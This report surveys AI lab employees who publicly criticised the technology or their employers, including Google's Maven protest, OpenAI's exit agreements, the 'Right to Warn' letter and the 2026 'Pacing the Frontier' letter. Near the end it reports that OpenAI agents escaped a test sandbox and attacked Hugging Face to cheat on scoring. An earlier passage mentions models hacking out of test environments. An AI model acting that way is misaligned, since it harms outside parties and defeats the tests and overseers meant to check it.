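# AI insiders who became public critics, compared with dissenters in other technologies

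## What counts as an insider turned critic

Since 2018, and much more often since 2023, researchers, engineers and managers at the companies that build the most capable AI systems have said publicly that the technology is dangerous, or that their employers are building it dangerously. Some said so as they resigned, while others kept their jobs. The harms they name range from manipulative chatbots to human extinction. These critics include a Nobel laureate, several chief executives and people little known outside their own teams.

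Many observers think that no other technology has had so many of its own builders warn against it. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quotes a post by Jason Calacanis, a technology investor and podcast host: "I've never seen so many technologists state their concerns so strongly". Seven months later, three researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, warned on a single night that AI could kill everyone. A comment in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) read, "Calling this unprecedented would be a gross understatement".

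Weaker versions of the claim allow for a precedent. *Behind the Curtain*, an Axios column from February 2024, opens by saying that the atomic bomb was the last time so much money went so quickly into something its creators admit could wipe out humanity. Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) attributes a similar view to some AI safety advocates and researchers, again with the bomb as the exception. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a historical survey by the research group AI Impacts, calls the situation unusual but "not completely unprecedented". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport saw nothing new in a former lab employee talking this way, but he was shocked that colleagues still at the lab agreed.

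These people are talking about different things. Calacanis is referring to how many technologists are worried and how loudly they say so, the Axios comment is about companies that warn against their own products, and Newport is surprised by who joined in. Any of these could be new without the others, so the terms need to be defined before anyone counts cases.

### Who counts

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier" in much the same sense. Its examples from March 2025 include models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. Including Alibaba's and Tencent's staff would add many potential critics but hardly any actual ones, because the critics named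 in the English-language press come almost entirely from American labs and from Google DeepMind in London.

An *insider* does, or once did, paid technical, policy or management work on the technology. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher at OpenAI until 2024, is an insider, but Calacanis is not, however well he knows the industry. The argument for listening to insiders in particular is that they see what outsiders cannot, including unreleased models. More than a dozen current and former lab employees made a version of this argument in a 2024 open letter. Digital Trends' *AI researchers warn of 'human extinction' threat without further oversight* reported that they described people in their position as among the few who can hold the companies to account.

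A *public critic* is an insider who says under their own name that the technology, or the way companies are building it, is dangerous. Zoë Hitzig qualifies because she resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 with a New York Times essay that, according to CNN (2026), objected to the company's advertising strategy and warned that ChatGPT could manipulate its users. The six OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter anonymously do not qualify. Two xAI co-founders who left the same week as Hitzig do not qualify either, because they gave no clear public reason.

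Some cases are borderline. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she opposed a plan to allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague and denied any link to the issues she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false". She objected internally, and the public knows of her objection through the Wall Street Journal, so she is not a public critic under the definition used here, although a looser one would include her.

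Chief executives pose a different problem, because the definition covers them too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, notes that people have often dismissed such predictions as marketing, or as a bid for regulation that suits the industry's leaders. This objection has some force against a person who owns a large stake in the company and sets its pace, but much less against a researcher who has just quit. A count that mixes the two will be hard to interpret, so it helps to know how many critics remain when executives are excluded.

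A *whistleblower* discloses non-public evidence of specific wrongdoing, as Frances Haugen did in 2021 when she gave internal Facebook documents to US regulators and the Wall Street Journal. A *warner* predicts harm in public without disclosing anything secret. The best-known example is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. According to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about risk, and he put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

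Journalists blur the line between whistleblowing and warning. *Why are AI leaders fleeing?* (2026) likens the recent exits to whistleblowing because departing Silicon Valley staff usually offer only something bland about a new chapter, but most of these exits are warnings. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew more attention than any before it, yet *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (Nikitas, 2026) points out that he cited no single incident and no particular decision to put speed before safety. Such warnings are harder to check than Haugen's claims, because she provided documents that reporters could read. Axios conceded in its own coverage that warnings this vague are "impossible to validate or appraise".

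### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the usual terms for how people react when an organisation declines. They can leave (exit), or complain and try to change things (voice). A shopper who dislikes a brand can easily switch to another, whereas voice takes time, effort and sometimes money, and works only if somebody listens. People should therefore tend to leave where leaving is easy, and speak up where leaving is hard or where they believe they have influence. Hirschman later qualified this by adding that for some people, the effort of speaking up for a cause is itself a reward.

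Leaving a company and criticising it have different consequences for lab employees than for shoppers. A sought-after engineer can find another job quickly, but may still lose money by criticising the company after leaving. A *non-disparagement agreement* is a contract in which a departing employee promises not to criticise the company. An employer can press the employee to sign by threatening their *vested equity*, the shares or options they have already earned.

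Insiders combine exit and voice in different ways. Hitzig did both at once, and the xAI co-founders left without public criticism. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI chose voice without exit. Both recorded video warnings for Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, while still employed, according to The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*. Nanda put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more, and Cerón Uribe described the labs as racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Campbell's departure fits Hirschman's model most closely, because she left OpenAI after voice had stopped working. She had found the organisation more siloed and the technology's direction harder to shape.

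In Hirschman's scheme, loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving when they otherwise would, so it delays exit almost by definition. It also often strengthens voice, at least in private, because people who do not want to leave have good reason to complain. But Hirschman thought that people who had given up a lot to join would be slow to admit that anything was wrong, and would then speak forcefully. Loyal employees normally complain to a manager before they go to a newspaper, so public criticism comes later still.

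Coxon says that staff at Anthropic understand the risks but believe no rival will act as responsibly, so their own company has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Anyone who accepts this argument for loyalty has a reason not to resign, because someone less careful may replace them. They also have a reason not to speak out, because criticising the company helps its less careful rivals. Hirschman noticed that American officials faced the same trap during the Vietnam War, since the case for staying inside an organisation to moderate it looks stronger the more damage the organisation can do.

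He also saw that people can leave an organization and still live with its effects. Parents who take their child out of a bad public school still live in a town full of its graduates. A researcher who quits a lab for fear of human extinction is worse off than the parents, because quitting provides no escape from that danger. In such cases leaving makes sense mainly as a way to fight from outside, which may be partly why so many AI resignations come with an open letter.

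### Four measures

The simplest measure is the *absolute number* of public critics. It is closely related to how much criticism the public hears, but it tends to grow with the industry, and it depends on what a person must do to count. In July 2026, employees across the frontier labs signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Lichtenberg reports more than 1,100 signers and Nolan more than 1,300. If every signer is a public critic, the total is far larger than any list of resignations. But signing a letter that company co-founders also signed is a much smaller step than resigning, and asking for tools to slow AI development is not quite the same as calling it dangerous.

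The *dissent rate* is the number of public critics divided by the number of people who could have become one. It can point the opposite way from the absolute number. Take two invented industries. The small one employs 2,000 people, of whom 20 become critics:

20 ÷ 2,000 = 1%

The large one employs 100,000 people and has 100 critics:

100 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1%

The large industry's dissent rate is a tenth of the small one's. But the large industry has five times as many critics, so a newspaper reader would think dissent was more common there.

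Most of the difficulty in comparing rates of dissent comes from deciding whom to count as an insider. If 20 of a small industry's 2,000 employees become critics, the rate is 1%. Including another 2,000 people who left before the count lowers it to 0.5%. An average can also hide differences between groups of employees. If 200 of the original 2,000 work on safety and 15 of the 20 critics are among them, the rate is 7.5% for safety staff and under 0.3% for everyone else. An industry that hires people to look for dangers will probably produce more employees who talk about dangers, so comparing it with an industry that never hired such people is partly comparing hiring policies. The employees who don't speak out matter too. Even while reporting the alarm of February 2026, Axios noted that most people at these companies remained bullish about steering the technology safely.

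*Seniority* matters because senior people usually know more about a company's plans and have more to lose by falling out with it. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, AI differs from the familiar picture of a worried engineer confronting complacent bosses, but this is one insider's impression of his colleagues. The critics who get the most attention are also not always the most senior. Ghaffary calls Coxon a "rank-and-file staffer", yet leading figures had issued similar warnings for years and received less attention. Job titles can also mislead. When Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026, the company told CNN that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards.

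The last measure is *content*, meaning whether the critic describes harm already done or predicts harm to come, and whether the target is one company's conduct or the whole field. Haugen described present harm at one company. Hitzig also criticized one company, but she was mostly worried about what its advertising might lead to. Hinton predicts harm from the technology no matter who builds it. Marks supported a forecast about the whole field with past incidents at more than one developer, in which AI models had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies' systems. Many of the gravest AI forecasts concern *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Sharma's letter cannot be classified in either respect. He wrote that "the world is in peril", mentioned Anthropic only vaguely and did not say why he was leaving.

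What critics say affects how much the other measures can show. The headcount is the same whether a hundred engineers say that one reactor has a faulty valve or that nobody should build reactors, but only in the second case have they turned against the technology.

### Why past dissent is harder to see

Two distortions affect any comparison across decades, and both make the present look more exceptional than it may be.

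One problem is that people remember the dissenters who turned out to be right, or whose employers punished them conspicuously. An engineer who objected in a memo, lost the argument and moved to another firm leaves almost no trace. The survey by AI Impacts found only a handful of cases in which scientists asked whether their own work might cause a global catastrophe, and in most of them the scientists preferred to keep the discussion among themselves. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, some physicists worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but the public learned of this only many years later. The surviving accounts of how much risk they would accept include a conversation that the novelist Pearl Buck recalled in 1959 and the physicist Hans Bethe's flat contradiction of it in 1976. Decades after the project, the writer David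 Brin, who feared that deliberate radio messages into space might attract hostile aliens, considered taking the dispute to journalists but preferred what he called the "collegiate approach". A newspaper search for public critics would not have found the physicists at the time, and might well have missed Brin.

The other distortion is social media, which makes today's dissent far more visible than earlier dissent. Lichtenberg compares three resignation posts that carried similar messages. Sharma's reached roughly 1 million views in 48 hours. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, drew 6.1 million with his post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, and Coxon's passed 100 million within days. A count of critics includes each of them once, regardless of audience size.

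Lichtenberg attributes part of the gap to the public's growing anger about data centres, which had made people more receptive to bad news about AI. He also points to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*, in which a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it, and each person who repeats it adds to the effect. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 100 million views are not evidence for or against Coxon being right. They are also poor evidence of how many people agree, since a cascade can make agreement look wider than it is. In the 1970s, by contrast, a worried engineer usually needed a willing reporter or a congressional committee to reach the public, and engineers who found neither left very few records for historians to count.

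## AI lab staff who spoke out, 2018 to 2024

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), declared in 1947 that he would stop publishing work that could help the military build guided missiles. In 1960 he warned that people who gave a fast machine the wrong goal might fail to stop it in time. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, disliked how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should never hand certain decisions to a computer.

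Both men were professors with secure jobs and no product to sell. The first large protest over AI inside a company took place at Google, four decades after Weizenbaum's book.

### Google, 2018 to 2021

In 2017 Google agreed to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine vision to pick out objects in drone footage. Many employees learned of it only in early 2018. Meredith Whittaker, who ran a research group at the company, wrote a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. More than 3,000 employees had signed by early April, and about a dozen resigned over the next few weeks. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review. In June it said it would let the contract lapse the following year. Days later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons,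 a rule it dropped in February 2025.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had roughly 85,000 employees at the time, so the dissent rate depends heavily on which act counts as dissent:

3,000 ÷ 85,000 ≈ 3.5% signed

12 ÷ 85,000 ≈ 0.014% resigned

Even the lower figure may be too high a count of public critics, in the sense used here, because the petition circulated inside the company and most of the people who signed or resigned never spoke to the press under their own names. They objected to who the customer was and how it would use the technology, and hardly any thought machine vision was dangerous in itself. That may be why the protest worked, since Google could give up one contract, still a small one, without changing its main business.

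Whittaker fared worse. In November 2018 she helped organise a walkout of some 20,000 staff, mainly over Google's handling of sexual misconduct. The next spring she said the company had told her to give up her outside work on AI ethics. Google denied retaliating. In June 2019 she told a House committee that technology workers needed whistleblower protections because the public had no other way of finding out what the companies were building. She left Google a month later.

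Unlike most of the Maven protesters, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had the job of looking for harm, as joint leaders of Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots. They argued that such models use a great deal of energy, absorb racist and sexist language from training data too large for anyone to check, and produce text so fluent that readers think the models understand it. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. That December, Google ended her employment immediately. She says the company fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

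Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter protesting Gebru's treatment. Pichai apologised that the episode had led some staff to question their place at Google, but did not reverse the decision. Mitchell then used a script to search her own work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. At least two engineers resigned in protest, and Samy Bengio, the research manager Gebru had reported to, left that spring.

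The two women wrote an academic paper as part of their job, and the dispute over it made them among the best-known critics in the field. They don't fit the model of an insider who decides to go public. Hirschman's idea of exit also fits poorly, because both say Google pushed them out.

### Anthropic's founders and Geoffrey Hinton

Dario Amodei resigned as OpenAI's vice president of research the same month Gebru lost her job. His sister Daniela, who ran safety and policy, left around the same time, as did several senior researchers, including the lead author of the paper on GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. In 2021 the group founded Anthropic to build powerful AI more safely than its rivals.

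Anthropic's founders said very little about why they had left OpenAI. OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure in friendly terms, and for years the founders mostly avoided criticising their old employer by name. Amodei has since explained that he saw little use in arguing with somebody else's vision when he could try out his own. A count of public critics made in 2021 would have missed all of them, although no other departure in this period changed the industry as much. It gave later dissenters from OpenAI a place to go, but it also added another company to the race that many of them were worried about.

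Geoffrey Hinton had worked part-time at Google since 2013, when it bought his start-up. In May 2023, aged 75 and having just left the company, he told the New York Times that a part of him regretted his life's work. In the nearer term, he worried about a flood of fake text and images, and about lost jobs. He also feared machines more intelligent than people. He had once thought they were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. He defended Google, saying it had acted very responsibly.

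In a television interview a day later, Hinton described Gebru's and Mitchell's concerns as less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker replied that Hinton had not supported the two women when they were taking real risks much earlier in their careers. Critics were divided in this way throughout the period. The Maven protesters, Gebru and Mitchell objected to things that companies were already doing to identifiable people, while Hinton mainly feared loss of control, which had not happened. Critics of present harms often thought that talk of extinction distracted from those harms and flattered the companies by making their products sound almost magically powerful. Those who shared Hinton's fear tended to think that present harms were real but small by comparison.

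Some people hold both views, but the remedies differ. Someone who worries about biased training data wants companies to document what they collect, while someone who worries about loss of control wants research on how to keep more capable systems in check, or wants companies to stop building them. The total number of critics between 2018 and 2023 is therefore larger than the number who agreed on anything specific.

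### OpenAI in 2024

The trouble at OpenAI had started the previous November, when its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it, and The Decoder reports that safety concerns also lay behind the decision. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman came back. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to fire him days before. Altman returned within the week, and a law firm's investigation later cleared him.

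Sutskever and Jan Leike led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Both resigned in mid-May 2024. Sutskever left without criticising anyone. In his farewell post, quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), he said he was "confident" that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can).

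Leike explained his resignation on 17 May in a series of posts, which *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* reproduces at length. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring, preparedness and the effects of AI on society, and doubted it was on course to get these right. Over the past years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also called building machines smarter than people "an inherently dangerous endeavor", and said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

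Reporters could check the complaint about computing power. When OpenAI announced the team, it promised the researchers 20% of the computing power the company had at the time. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept this promise and repeatedly turned down requests for the specialised chips the researchers needed. OpenAI could partly dispute this, because CNBC's reporting, carried by NBC Los Angeles, describes the pledge as spread over four years. But the company broke up the team after less than a year and moved some of its members to other groups.

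In his last post, Leike told the colleagues he had left behind that he was counting on them to change OpenAI's culture. Altman responded that he was sad to see Leike leave and that the company had more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic.

Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI a month before Leike, with much less attention. He had worked in its governance division since 2022, joining in the hope that the company would behave more responsibly as it came closer to AGI. He said he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and quit. Unlike most people who left, he refused to sign the exit papers. He expected this to cost him his vested equity, worth about $2 million. The Decoder quotes him as saying this was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

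### How the exit agreement worked

OpenAI's employees held units in a holding company rather than ordinary shares, and they could sell them only when OpenAI organised a sale. When they accepted the units, they agreed to sign a release of claims within 60 days of leaving or lose even their vested units. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue, and few new employees gave the requirement much thought.

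The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave departing staff, who saw the release only as they were leaving, turned a routine waiver into a ban on criticism. In exchange for signing, an employee would "retain all equity Units" that had vested, which the employee had already earned. The employee promised, with no end date, not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The employee also had to keep the terms secret from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and was liable if any of them disclosed the terms. If OpenAI could establish a breach, it could take back the units and claim damages and legal costs.

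The agreement still allowed signers to give information to federal and state agencies, comply with court orders and exercise certain rights under labour law. A good lawyer might also have argued that a sober warning about AI risk is not "calculated" to harm anyone's reputation, but a former employee would have risked most of their savings by relying on that argument. Kelsey Piper of Vox, who broke the story, read the agreement as forbidding people to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reports that in two cases she reviewed, the papers expired after only seven days.

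The secrecy clause barred people who had signed from saying so. Only someone who had refused, and so put their equity at risk, could describe the offer freely. Kokotajlo had refused, and he talked to Piper. Her first report appeared on the same day as Leike's posts.

Altman answered the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he "did not know this was happening". He also said that the company had been rewriting its exit papers for about a month. Piper followed up on 22 May with leaked documents. According to Business Insider, one of them, dated 10 April 2023, carried Altman's signature, and Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that other senior executives had also signed papers containing the equity terms. Altman's signature does not prove that he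 knew about the terms, since chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely, but it makes it harder to blame the practice on somebody junior. Although OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, the threat of doing so could still keep people quiet.

On 23 May, six days after the first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) notes that the release covered most former staff but not those whose clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress the company had caused. Kokotajlo kept his equity after all, but he and other former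 employees still could not disclose confidential information.

There is direct evidence that the clause silenced people. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left OpenAI more than a year earlier, said after the company released him from the clause that he had agreed to it only to avoid losing his vested equity. Nobody knows how many others would have spoken. Any list of OpenAI's critics before May 2024 is probably incomplete, and reporters could not tell which former employees were content and which were staying quiet to keep their equity.

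### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen people, six of them anonymously, signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), published on 4 June. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI. The other two came from Google DeepMind, and one of them had previously been at Anthropic.

| Signatories | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI staff | 0 | 4 |
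| Former OpenAI staff | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 6 |

None of the four current OpenAI employees gave their names. Space War, citing the New York Times, reports that they feared retaliation. Seven months earlier, more than 700 of their colleagues had signed a letter threatening to resign in support of Altman, though signing is easier when almost everyone else at the company is signing too.

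The letter lists dangers from both sides of the older argument, from entrenched inequality and misinformation to loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". Hinton endorsed it, along with two other prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Most of the letter, however, concerns the great deal that AI companies know, and outsiders do not, about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. The companies have only weak obligations to share this information with governments. Employees could disclose it, but confidentiality agreements stop them. Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

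They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Companies would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. They would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
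3. They would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, provided that the staff protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other routes had failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first point for itself two weeks earlier. The fourth point was the most radical, because it asked companies to tolerate leaks. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one existed, but argued that until such a channel existed, staff should remain free to go to the public.

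In its reply, OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected the four demands. It said in a statement printed by Android Authority (2024) that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" for staff and to a new Safety and Security Committee, led by board members according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline partly met the second demand, but the signatories had wanted a channel that also reached regulators and an independent body. The committee was even less independent, because Altman sat on it. OpenAI has since published a policy on raising concerns that prohibits retaliation. In the version in force since January 2026, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company asks staff to escalate AI safety concerns that ordinary discussion has not resolved.

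Some readers found the letter short on specifics. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build AGI first, yet made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggests that the signatories' agreements stopped them from saying more. This is plausible, and the exit papers partly support it, but outsiders could not test it because the signatories would have published the same letter whether or not they had damning secrets. This report classes the signatories as warners who were asking for the freedom to become whistleblowers.

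### What the signatories did next

Other OpenAI insiders had been making more specific allegations. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired from its Superalignment team in April, said in June that he had angered managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. He said the company's stated reason for firing him was that he had shared a document with outside researchers. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his firing. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was careful to present the story as Aschenbrenner's own version. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators.

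That summer, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI about its non-disclosure agreements and cited the "Right to Warn" letter. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote to Altman and compared the insiders' warnings with his earlier testimony, in which he had called it "vital" that AI companies follow safety requirements.

In August Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI researchers who worked on the dangers of AGI had left. He named several, including John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over some of Leike's responsibilities. This is weaker evidence of dissent than it sounds, because most of the others gave no public reason. Schulman had gone to Anthropic to concentrate on safety research, and he said a lack of support at OpenAI was not why he left.

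OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and would have protected employees who reported problems. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another signatory, responded with an open letter saying that they were disappointed but not surprised, and pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation. In September more than 100 current and former employees of frontier labs, about eight times the number who had signed "Right to Warn", urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. He vetoed it at the end of the month.

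Saunders testified on 17 September before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, at a hearing on the views of AI insiders. He had spent three years at OpenAI, part of that time on the Superalignment team. He told senators that AGI might arrive in as little as three years and that nobody knew how to make sure such systems would be safe. He also said that for long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the company's controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Unlike his warnings about AGI, this was a specific claim about the company's past conduct, based on inside knowledge, but he gave the senators no documents.

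The other witnesses were Mitchell, whom Google had fired three and a half years earlier; Helen Toner, who had been on the OpenAI board that removed Altman; and David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta. Mitchell and Saunders had different main fears, but they agreed that the public depended too heavily on what the companies chose to reveal, and that employees who revealed more needed legal protection.

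The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig had advised the "Right to Warn" group without charge. In April 2025 he asked a federal court to hear from 12 former OpenAI employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Fortune, 2025). Four of them, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright, had signed the letter. In their brief, the 12 accused OpenAI of abandoning the nonprofit mission that had attracted them to the company. By then Kokotajlo was running the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that publishes forecasts of AI development. Neel Nanda, the only person to sign the letter by name while working at a frontier lab, kept his job at Google DeepMind.

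## Resignations and staff letters at AI labs, 2025 and 2026

The 12 former OpenAI employees who went to court in April 2025 wanted to stop OpenAI's nonprofit from losing control of its business. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, and from 2019 the nonprofit's board controlled the company that builds and sells the models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end that control. Under the plan, the company would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders, and the nonprofit would receive shares in it.

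The 12 filed an amicus brief, an argument that people outside a lawsuit offer to the judge. They wrote that OpenAI's leaders had described the nonprofit's control as essential to the mission and had used it to recruit staff.

Later that month about ten former employees, some of whom were also behind the brief, signed an open letter called *Not For Private Gain* with Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent supporters. It was addressed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce charities' duties to the public and could have blocked the plan. On 5 May OpenAI said that, having talked to both attorneys general, it had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after all. It finished a revised restructuring that October. It is hard to say how much the former employees contributed, because Elon Musk was suing over the same plan and the attorneys general had begun asking their own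 questions.

Steven Adler, a safety researcher and one of the 12, had already spoken out alone. In January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, he announced that he had quit OpenAI and called the labs' race towards AGI a risky gamble. By June, Axios had counted at least ten people, including several senior managers, who had left leading AI companies over serious fears about the technology, according to Holod's *СМИ* (2025).

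### Advertising and the Pentagon

The resignations of early 2026 were mostly about what the companies were selling and to whom. Zoë Hitzig argued in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.", that people had built up an "archive of human candor" by telling ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and careers. A company that sells advertising built on such an archive has a reason to keep people talking and to steer what they do. Scripps News quotes her as saying that OpenAI may already have begun to erode its own principles to maximise engagement. OpenAI had said earlier that it was looking for sustainable ways to earn money.

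Her argument depends only on the premise that advertising will do to chatbots what it did to social media, not on any forecast about superhuman machines. Outsiders can judge that premise as the advertisements appear.

Mrinank Sharma's letter, posted on 9 February, is much harder to assess. He came nearest to criticising Anthropic when he said he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", a remark quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. That could be a complaint about Anthropic's managers or an admission about himself and his colleagues. He left to write and to study poetry.

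Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned soon afterwards amid a dispute over the company's deal with the Pentagon. Gizmodo reports that Altman conceded the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Kalinowski wrote that she had deep respect for Altman and was proud of what the team had built. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left Google DeepMind over a Pentagon deal there. Both resembled the Project Maven protesters of 2018 more than Hinton, since each objected to an agreement that their employer could have declined to sign.

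### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did this mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that roughly 700 had joined the attack.

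A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Staff had been circulating the text before the disclosure, so the attack cannot have prompted it, though it probably brought in signatures. The employees wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of progress outpacing people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. In a one-sentence request, the employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

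The signatories want tools for a deliberate slowdown to exist but leave open whether anyone should ever use them, which is much less than calling for a pause. They also focus on one kind of work, in which AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems. They do not specify the tools, but a deliberate slowdown would at least require a way for each company and country to check that the others had slowed down too.

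In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the letter's wide support to its wording. The letter separates preparing to act from acting, uses the word "pacing" instead of pausing or stopping, and leaves out the full extent of the danger. People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is could therefore all sign it. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, signed it while saying he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

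The letter had about 1,130 signatures shortly after it came out on 28 July, 1,224 a day later and more than 1,300 by September, so reported totals vary by date. The signatories included Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who run research at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist for AI; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and its head of AI safety. Jan Leike and John Schulman, who had both left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, also signed. Schulman had since become chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Mowshowitz noticed only one conspicuous absence among the big American developers, Musk's xAI, which had become part of SpaceX.

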